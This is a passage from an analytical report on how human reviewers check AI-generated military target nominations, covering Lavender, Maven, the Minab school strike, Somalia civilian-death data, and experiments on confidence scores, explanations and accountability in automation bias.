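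In The Washington Post's December 2024 account, the IDF said that its tools had made a "human-led process" more accurate. That claim is compatible with reports of checks lasting seconds, though it is sometimes read as contradicting them, because people can lead a process from start to finish and still spend 20 seconds on one part of it. RUSI more cautiously notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

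### How many analysts a longer check would need

Supporters and critics both treat time as the scarce resource. The table shows how much time a slower check would have taken if someone had reviewed all 37,000 names once and each reviewer had worked 12 hours a day.

| Time per nomination | Total hours | Reviewers needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 19 |
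| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 111 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 441 |

A half-hour review would have taken 90 times as long as B.'s check. It would still have needed only 111 people for two weeks, a large but conceivable team for an army that had decided to attack tens of thousands of individuals. The army might have had far fewer trained analysts who could read the intelligence, and they would also have had other duties.

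If half-hour reviews had caught 60 per cent of the 3,700 errors implied by a 10 per cent error rate, the army would have spent about eight extra hours of analysts' time for each wrongly identified person it removed from the target list. This is relevant to the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, since these strikes hit family homes. The estimate does not hold if analysts could not have found the errors from the evidence they had, for example when a phone had changed hands and no recorded call or other source showed it.

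B.'s workload suggests that the checks were short by policy. Clearing 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken him only 20 minutes, though he may have had plenty of other work, since he said that commanders were shouting for more targets.

### American figures for the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines those detections with other intelligence and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), reports that capacity rose from about 1,000 to about 5,000 targets a day. She describes a targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" while working through the software's proposals.

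Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, but the time available to check each one depends on how many people share the work. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who led the US agency that runs Maven, has said that a 20-person targeting team at Fort Bragg outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If 20 people working 12 hours a day had to check 1,000 targets a day, they could spend about 14 minutes on each. At 5,000 targets, they would have less than three minutes.

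A system's capacity also differs from its actual use. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, or roughly 430 a day. Whitworth's far higher figure of 1,000 decisions an hour includes possible targets that staff dismissed as well as those they chose. A click on "accept" may only confirm that a shape in an image is a rocket launcher, with vetting, legal advice and a commander's decision still to come, or it may be the last time anyone looks at the target's identity. Manson's account of the targeter is more worrying if she saw the second kind of click.

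Maven's accuracy varies greatly by location. Airwars reports that it can drop below 30 per cent in desert areas such as western Iraq, where weather changes the landscape. Like the 60 per cent that Military Times reported, this figure measures object detection, not target nomination. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

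### The school at Minab

When a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, critics quickly suspected AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts and old data were to blame. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, a fixed site that had probably been on a US target list for years. Central Command maintains that list and military lawyers examine it, so nobody would have needed software to nominate the compound.

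Reviewers normally check such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they have computer vision software compare satellite images taken at different times. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. His sources were mostly describing usual practice, and they partly inferred their account of this target from it.

Evidence that could have saved the school was available. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A reviewer who compared a recent image with an old one would have had a reason to question the target.

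That comparison need not have taken long. At ten minutes per target, checking the 1,000 or so targets that US forces struck in the first day would have taken 167 hours, or about two days for four people working around the clock. Lack of time may have played a part at Minab, but the known facts point more towards a routine that did not require anyone to look outside the file.

The most specific public finding is still that a note an analyst made in 2019 never reached the target database. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime.

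Minab is a useful comparison because, on this evidence, human checking failed there without a machine having nominated the target. Removing the software would not have produced a good check. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since it can take in more images and public records than people can. That is plausible for software set to search for changes, but software that only read the target database would have repeated the error. Maven may still have played an undisclosed part, because it can rank targets as well as suggest them.

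### Strikes in Syria and Iraq

In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports the attack, drawing on Manson's book for Maven's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

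If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then concluded that the people inside were a threat. That person had minutes at most, in the middle of a raid, and what else the commander knew is not public. A force that counted only Maven's mistakes would not count this strike.

It can be hard to find out whether AI helped select a target. In February 2024, a strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when US forces attacked more than 85 targets. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

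### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, makes a broader comparison between the two years before December 2017 and the two years after. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia that US special forces used, in that month. The comparison was possible because Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog summary of the article, gives the counts.

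| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so greater harm per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (at least 31 of 153) is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

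The counts are disputed. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported Airwars' estimate that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. General Stephen Townsend, its commander at the time, had earlier written that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current. The new comparison gives a minimum of 104 deaths for four years, more than the 2020 minimum for the whole period, so Airwars must have revised its records or changed what it includes.

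The bigger difficulty is that the human check changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically". According to The War Horse's summary of his account, staff under the old standard had to support a strike with evidence such as informants, live video and intercepted communications. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors.

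Looser rules would produce more strikes, and probably more harm from each, whether or not Maven worked. Maven could even have reduced the harm those rules would otherwise have caused. Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that the software made targeting more accurate, and the comparison supports that.

A tighter comparison would begin after the rule change, which came about nine months before Maven arrived. Airwars' records could show whether strikes and civilian harm had already jumped by the autumn of 2017. Even then, the figures would be weak evidence about reviewers, because a strike that hits the right man can also kill his neighbours, so civilian deaths do not measure wrong nominations, and no public record lists the nominations that reviewers rejected. The Pentagon also keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided.

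### What a short review can prove

The length of a review limits what one person could have checked. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can compare coordinates with a photograph or listen to a voice, but cannot assess a month of a man's movements.

The count does not show how much work came before. Dozens of analysts may have worked on a depot on the American list over ten years, and the officer who looks at it for two minutes on the eve of a strike may only need to check whether anything has changed. The same defence of a short review can be made for some of the targets in Gaza. The first names that officers put into the tracking software included members of Hamas's special forces and anti-tank units, on whom Israel may have held files. The defence is much weaker for the junior men. According to B., the army had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were.

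Earlier work can also mislead. Minab had a long file, and its age was the problem.

B.'s description of the check is therefore stronger evidence than the time he reported. Spending ten minutes confirming that a suspect was male would have caught no more errors than spending 20 seconds. The laboratory experiments on time limits support this, since people with unlimited time still followed most of the wrong advice. A short review time is good evidence of a poor check when the task plainly needs longer and nobody else has done it.

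### The records that would settle it

An army could measure its own catch rate without new technology by having a separate team thoroughly investigate a random sample of nominations, then comparing the team's findings with the ordinary reviewers' decisions. With 500 nominations and an error rate of 10 per cent, the team would find about 50 wrong ones. If the reviewers had rejected 30 of those, their catch rate would be 60 per cent, give or take 14 points, and their decisions on the other 450 would give the false rejection rate. The team could stop any strike on a wrong target and still record what the reviewer had decided.

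By late October 2023, Israeli army staff had apparently checked several hundred of Lavender's nominations by hand but had not compared that sample with reviewers' decisions, which would have shown whether the human check removed any of the errors. According to the officers, the army used the result of the hand check to decide that less checking was enough.

The investigating team would need sources that the software had not used, or it would confirm the same mistakes. To answer the objection about earlier work, the army would also have to log whether a person or a machine first proposed each target, who examined it, when, and which sources they opened. Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that US investigators cannot always establish even whether a person or a machine first proposed a target.

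## Whether confidence scores and explanations help reviewers reject wrong targets

When Israeli staff checked a sample of Lavender's nominations by hand, they got a single accuracy figure for the whole list. A figure for each entry would be more useful to a reviewer, and many systems supply one. This confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely the output is to be correct, such as 90 per cent for the label "weapons store". Some systems also give an explanation, which shows part of the data or reasoning behind the output. Designers hope that both will help reviewers see which nominations to doubt.

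### What a score of 90 per cent should mean

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right. For example, 90 per cent of the outputs that score 90 per cent should be right. To measure calibration, testers group outputs with known correct answers by score and find the gap between each group's average score and the share that was right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

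Suppose software gives each of 1,000 buildings a 90 per cent confidence score for being a weapons store, and investigators later find that only 700 were. A reviewer who believed the score would expect 100 errors, but there were 300.

The Brier score is another common measure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For these buildings it is

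0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

If the software had given every building 70 per cent, the result would have been 0.21. The overconfident scores got 0.25, the same as a system that answered "50 per cent" every time, so by this measure they are no better than having no information.

An overconfident score does the most damage when the reviewer has evidence against the nomination. Suppose a photograph shows vegetables stacked at the door, a sight three times as likely at a shop as at a weapons store. A reviewer who accepts the score starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the building is a weapons store, and the photograph reduces them to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The true starting odds were 7 to 3, which the photograph reduces to 7 to 9, or 44 per cent. The reviewer would therefore approve a building that is probably a shop, despite weighing the photograph correctly.

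Good calibration does not by itself show which nominations are wrong. A system that gave all 1,000 buildings a confidence score of 70 per cent would be perfectly calibrated if 300 were errors, but the scores would not help the reviewer find them. If the system could accurately give half the buildings 90 per cent and the other half 50, then 250 of the errors would be in the second half, and the reviewer could spend more time there. The remaining 50 errors would probably get less attention than before. Scores are less useful for this on targeting lists, because the software nominates only what scores above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 85, every entry scores between 85 and 100, and the small differences do little to show the reviewer which entries to check more closely.

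### Why resemblance is not the chance of a lawful target

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxies, which only tend to accompany those features. An enemy uniform is usually a very good proxy. Against a group whose members wear no uniform, software has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten of a system's proxies has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the group, and someone who shows nine has a probability of 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing.

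Wolf reads Lavender's reported rating from 1 to 100 as the probability that a person is a militant. That reading is justified only if someone has checked the ratings against known cases and found that they match the share of people at each rating who were militants. A rating can rank people correctly without being a probability.

Two men who resemble known militants equally closely can also have very different chances of being militants, depending on how common militants are in their districts. Suppose a pattern of calls and movements fits 80 per cent of an armed group's members and 2 per cent of other adults. In a district where 1,000 of 10,000 adults belong to the group, the pattern fits 800 members and 180 others, so 82 per cent of the people it fits are members. In a district where only 100 of 10,000 adults belong, it fits 80 members and 198 others, so just 29 per cent are members.

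Even an accurate probability of membership would leave two more questions open. The first is whether the man at a certain address is the person the software classified. Wolf distinguishes this step from classifying a person, as a militant for example, and points out that conventional procedures usually need only one of the two steps for a given target, whereas a system like Lavender needs both. The second is whether a member is a fighter or a civilian employee of the same organisation. In an invented example, if the chance of membership is 90 per cent, 85 per cent of such members are fighters, and the tracked phone is with its owner 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the strike would hit a fighter is about 73 per cent, although the screen would still show 90 per cent.

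Membership can also lapse. In the Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, a soldier said some colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the people on the list were still active militants.

Wolf argues that measuring how often the software is wrong may itself be a legally required precaution. Commanders may weigh how much a safeguard would hinder an operation against how many civilians it would spare, which requires knowing the error rate. Halving the errors, for example, matters much more if 20 nominations in 100 are wrong than if one is.

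### What happens when operators see how reliable the machine is

Combat identification devices identify friendly soldiers much as IFF identifies friendly aircraft. A unit on the rifle queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet, and if no answer comes, the device reports the person as unknown. That person may be a friend whose equipment has failed, as with the Tornado.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated combat identification device and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their behaviour more appropriately as its reliability changed. This was measured through response bias, a person's general readiness to fire, which is different from the ability to tell friend from enemy. A soldier who learns that the device's "unknown" response often means a friend may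 hold fire more often against friends and enemies alike.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put the reliability information on the display itself. Participants relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined identity and reliability than when it showed them separately. They also told targets apart better with a mesh pattern than with a pie chart. In a second experiment with still scenes, that advantage appeared only when the device was less reliable. Together, the two studies suggest that reliability information helps soldiers and that how it is displayed can matter.

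A confidence score that changes from case to case should be more useful than a figure for an aid's overall reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a score with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

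That last finding shows that the pilots had feedback a target reviewer lacks. When a pilot treated the wrong problem, the pilot could see evidence of the mistake in how the aircraft responded, and a low confidence reading was a reason to believe that evidence. A file on a suspected militant does not change in response to the reviewer's decision. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a changing confidence score when they have another way to test the advice.

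*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* reports another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots flew with no aid, with a status display, which reported the icing condition, or with a command display, which showed what to do about it. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Rovira and colleagues found a similar difference between types of aid in their simulated command post.

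A system's confidence also persuades people, whether or not they have grounds for believing it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task and an imperfect aid, presented as an expert or a novice with 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence. Participants were more willing to follow a highly confident expert. West Point cadets similarly deferred more to an adviser that researchers described as fully tested, though it was wrong just as often. Making a badly calibrated score more prominent will make the check worse.

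Good confidence scores may not improve decisions either. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped people trust the AI when it deserved trust, but this was not enough to make their joint decisions more accurate. They suggest that improvement also depends on whether people know things that can make up for the AI's mistakes. In the earlier formula, a score can raise n by showing reviewers where to look, but it does not raise v, the share of errors that their evidence could expose.

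Showing confidence scores as frequencies might help reviewers. Gardony et al. review research on displaying uncertainty and report that people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understand frequencies such as "1 out of 10" better than percentages. A targeting screen could state, for example, that six of the last 20 similar entries that staff investigated were wrong, but only if the army had carried out those investigations.

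Feedback meant to calibrate people's trust in a machine seems to help less than making the machine more transparent. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), making an automated adviser more transparent had benefits, but the feedback did not make people's use of the adviser more accurate.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

An explanation might list the facts that raised a man's score, highlight part of an image, or give reasons in a paragraph of text. Even a poor explanation can have an effect. Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, found that showing people an aid's algorithm affected how much they said they trusted the aid, whether the algorithm appeared as text or as a graphic.

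*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether AI explanations improve people's decisions. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable and answered law-school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations brought no further gain because they made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

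Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found something similar among professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, and built some of the AI models to make systematic errors, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from the faulty models lowered that by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps could reveal that a model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, but few clinicians seem to have used them that way.

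Other experiments show that explanations can help people reject wrong suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. Participants who could earn more also relied less on wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation helps when it reduces that effort.

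Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argue that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the answer, and that most do not. Someone can trace a highlighted route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. But a list of words that influenced a verdict on a book review doesn't help someone check the verdict, which may be wrong even though the words are in the review.

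Targeting involves both kinds of problem. If the software matches coordinates to a building, the screen can show the map and the photograph side by side, so a mismatch will be visible. The reasons for listing a man as a militant are more like the list of words, because all of them may be true of a civilian. In a city under bombardment, for example, many civilians change address often.

Wolf doubts that an operator could retrace how the software combined so many proxies, especially in the time that operations allow. He expects the operator instead to look at the proposal and some of the data and judge whether the proposal seems plausible. An explanation that lists only incriminating facts will make most nominations seem plausible.

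*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI supplied explanations or confidence scores. That average covers easy and difficult checks and useful and useless explanations, so it does not contradict the maze experiments. But an army should not assume that adding either feature will improve its reviewers' decisions.

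### More approvals are not always better approvals

A display can lead reviewers to approve more nominations without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are lawful, and reviewers wary of the software approve 720 of the lawful ones and 60 of the 100 errors. The table compares three displays, each of which halves the number of lawful targets that reviewers reject.

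| | Lawful targets approved | Wrong targets approved | All approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 720 | 60 | 780 | 7.7% |
| Display A: reviewers agree more with everything | 810 | 80 | 890 | 9.0% |
| Display B: reviewers agree more only when the software is right | 810 | 60 | 870 | 6.9% |
| Display C: reviewers also catch more errors | 810 | 30 | 840 | 3.6% |

All three displays raise approvals, and Display A raises them the most. But 20 of the 110 approvals that Display A adds are wrong, a much higher share than among the approvals reviewers were already giving. A researcher who counted only approvals would miss these errors and conclude that all three displays had reduced algorithm aversion, with Display A the most successful.

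In the Israeli result, extra detail closed the gap in approval between machine and human advice, which is compatible with all three displays. The gap could also have closed because participants approved fewer of the officers' proposals. If the software were wrong twice as often as the officers, reviewers with good judgment would still approve its proposals less often, so the gap should have stayed open.

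A rise in approval is weak evidence that participants were reading the source data more carefully, because approval depended partly on who was deciding. According to a reader's summary of *Black Box Warfare*, in a comment below Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. The source data may still have let participants judge each proposal on its evidence, so that it no longer mattered who had made it.

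Armies can make the same mistake when they assess their own systems. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. But an analyst who defers to the software also produces a match. The match rate would be evidence of the software's accuracy only if analysts reached their conclusions without seeing its answer and used evidence it did not have.

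### What a reviewer's screen could show

The source data itself is the most obvious candidate for helping reviewers reject wrong targets. The Israeli experiments tested its effect on approval. Its value for catching errors depends on the kind of error. The NZ Herald's article reports that Hamas operatives used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as a code for a bomb, and that Israeli software could not tell coded conversations from ones about fruit. A reviewer who saw a summary that read "discussed explosives" would be inclined to agree. Someone who understood Arabic and had the recording might notice that the men were discussing the price of melons. Source data is little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret it, and the same article reports that the intelligence unit had cut its Arabic specialists while it hired engineers.

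A screen could also show where each item came from. Israeli reports to commanders left this out, although individual analysts could open the information behind a prediction. Two people told the Post that the army originally required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. Wolf describes this kind of check, in which the operator applies features that the software did not use, as the second way to catch a false nomination. Showing the number of independent human sources, even when it is zero, would make their absence harder to overlook, but none of the experiments described here tested such a display.

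Adding the date of collection would take almost no effort, and it might have helped at Minab. No experiment described here tested this either. If reviewers see old dates on most entries and cannot get new images, they will probably learn to ignore the dates.

Evidence against a nomination is harder to supply, although this type of software may already calculate some of it. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows nine incriminating features has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the group, and a tenth feature, being female, reduces that to 0.1 per cent. A single score does not show which facts counted against the nomination or how much. Designers could list them next to the facts that counted in favour. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by showing some participants the case for the AI's second choice as well as its first, but this did not improve accuracy over showing the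 confidence score alone. The reviews and test questions in that study were hard to verify, so contrary evidence might help more when the reviewer can follow it up.

A list of what the system did not examine would address omission errors. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander with aircraft short of fuel and a targeting screen full of buildings. Software highlights one building, and the choice "collapses to one bright box". The commander then weighs only the options the software has let through. One commenter on Schneier's post, who says he has worked with analysts, makes a related objection to explanations, that a reviewer who can see some of the inputs cannot tell whether the software has left others out. For the shop, a useful screen might state that the software had no images since May, no information about the flat upstairs, and no data on customers who do not carry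 phones.

Software could also decline to advise when it has too little information. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI withholds its advice on some of six decisions and the researchers then measure how readily people accept its advice on two more. The researchers note that people always interpret missing advice based on why they think it is missing. A reviewer might conclude that software that sometimes withholds advice must be right when it gives it, and then check its nominations less. Missing warnings about civilians are ambiguous in the same way. If the screen shows no warning for the upstairs flat, the reviewer needs to know whether the software looked and found nobody, and how often it is wrong when it finds nobody. A confidence score for the label "weapons store" doesn't provide this information.

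## Responsibility and moral distance in approving a machine's recommendation

A better screen helps only if the reviewer makes the effort to use it, which may depend on whether they feel the decision is their own. One prediction is that reviewers who expect to answer for their choices will check harder, and another is that those who feel the software has in effect already decided will check less and may find it easier to approve a killing. Officials who point to the named commander behind each strike are assuming that accountability makes people check harder.

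### What people have to answer for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Holding students accountable for how fast they responded or how closely they followed the moving target did not help. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, notes that accountability also improved the students' overall performance.

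An analyst whose commanders shout for more targets, as B. reported from Gaza, is held accountable for speed. These results suggest that such pressure would not make reviewers catch more errors, however strongly they felt it.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) used a task closer to targeting, a simulated combat identification exercise. Fifty-two students did the exercise with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

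It seems harder to make professionals feel more accountable than they already do, since the attempt with airline pilots described earlier had no significant effect. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that both students and pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's request adds nothing. Or perhaps careful people both check more and feel more accountable, in which case an army could not make its analysts careful by telling them they are responsible.

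The evidence is also thin. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation. In his own experiment, 40 people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed he was collecting no data. The two groups differed on three of eleven measures, including how many resources they shared with the partner, but their combined scores with the partner did not differ significantly. He also notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. A reviewer may work through names for months, but experiments tend to be short.

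Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who their audience will be. An analyst normally knows the commander, and often what the commander wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper about managers, note that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. An analyst who must justify every choice to someone impatient for targets may put effort into writing acceptable justifications rather than into checking the targets.

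### A second person in the crew

Armies often respond to doubts about one reviewer by adding another. Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. Crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second person made no significant difference.

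Psychologists have found that people often put in less effort when they share a task, which they call social loafing. Cummings suggests that people may treat the computer as another member of the group and shift responsibility onto it, so she proposes involving as few people as possible in a decision. In Skitka's study, however, pairs did no worse than individuals, so the result does not show that fewer people would do better.

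### The machine as a moral buffer

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for something that separates people from the harm they do and makes it easier for them to feel that the act was not really theirs. She thinks a computer can be a moral buffer in two ways. It puts distance between the user and the victim, who becomes a symbol on a screen. Users may also treat the computer as though it were making the choice, especially when it acts with little explanation. Once it has been right for long enough, they may accept its recommendations as authoritative.

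Cummings gives the example of APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but she worries that a busy doctor who has found it reliable could come to feel that the computer had decided to switch off life support. She also criticises a military planning tool in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered help to people planning missile strikes.

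Most of Cummings's evidence comes from research on other topics. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused to continue when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of contact. That supports her claim about distance, but in those experiments a person, not a machine, gave the instructions. In another study she cites, 29 male computer science students said in interviews that computers were at least partly responsible for computer errors. The interviews did not test whether the students would check a computer's work less carefully as a result.

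Moral distance also depends on what the reviewer sees. Woolley (2025) writes that drone crews can become "intimately familiar" with the personal lives of people they may kill, and can watch the effect on the family afterwards. A crew in another country may therefore feel closer to a target than an analyst a few miles away who sees only a name and a score.

Skitka's first experiment tested this more directly. Students with the automated aid said how far it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it failed to announce (0.44). These are strong relationships for a group of 39. But the students answered after flying, so some may have been describing what they had done. Those who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors,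 and the experiment cannot separate the effects of that belief from those of a wish to pass on responsibility.

### Felt responsibility in military scenarios

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue (2025) had cadets play drone operators who made decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. The cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI, and the researchers conclude that the AI's behaviour influenced the cadets' moral choices.

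The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, without asking about it directly. A common method is to have people estimate the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the effect. This implicit sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations. A cadet could therefore have a strong implicit sense of having caused an attack and still claim less responsibility for it when asked.

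The cadets felt less responsible with both AIs, which fits Cummings's idea but does not show that they became careless. An AI that advises restraint can make a person feel less responsible for holding fire, just as an aggressive one can for attacking. The cadets may also have been right to feel less responsible, since the AI did influence what they chose. To link the feeling to verification, researchers would have to show that the cadets who felt least responsible also missed the largest number of wrong recommendations.

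A human adviser may relieve people of responsibility as much as a machine does. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months on command exercises with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. The adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards that choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

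No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. Even so, the similarity between the two groups is some evidence against the idea that machines are especially likely to make killing feel like someone else's decision. The cadets' readiness to change their minds twice also suggests that the most recent recommendation strongly influenced them, whatever its source.

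Refusing an order can also feel less like one's own act. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared civilians and officer cadets who disobeyed an order and found that the cadets had a weaker sense of agency, even when they disobeyed for someone else's benefit. The orders in the study came from people, but the finding is relevant where officers have to treat a machine's list almost as an order, as +972's sources said they did.

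Experiments with money support moral buffering more clearly. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, who behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people dividing money gave the other person less if they involved an AI. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve it, perhaps because they would have felt worse about making a selfish choice themselves. If the same is true of targeting, the officers most troubled by killing may be the most eager to leave the decision to the software. But these participants could profit from behaving badly, whereas a reviewer who approves a doubtful nomination usually saves only time and effort.

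### Why blame can push reviewers either way

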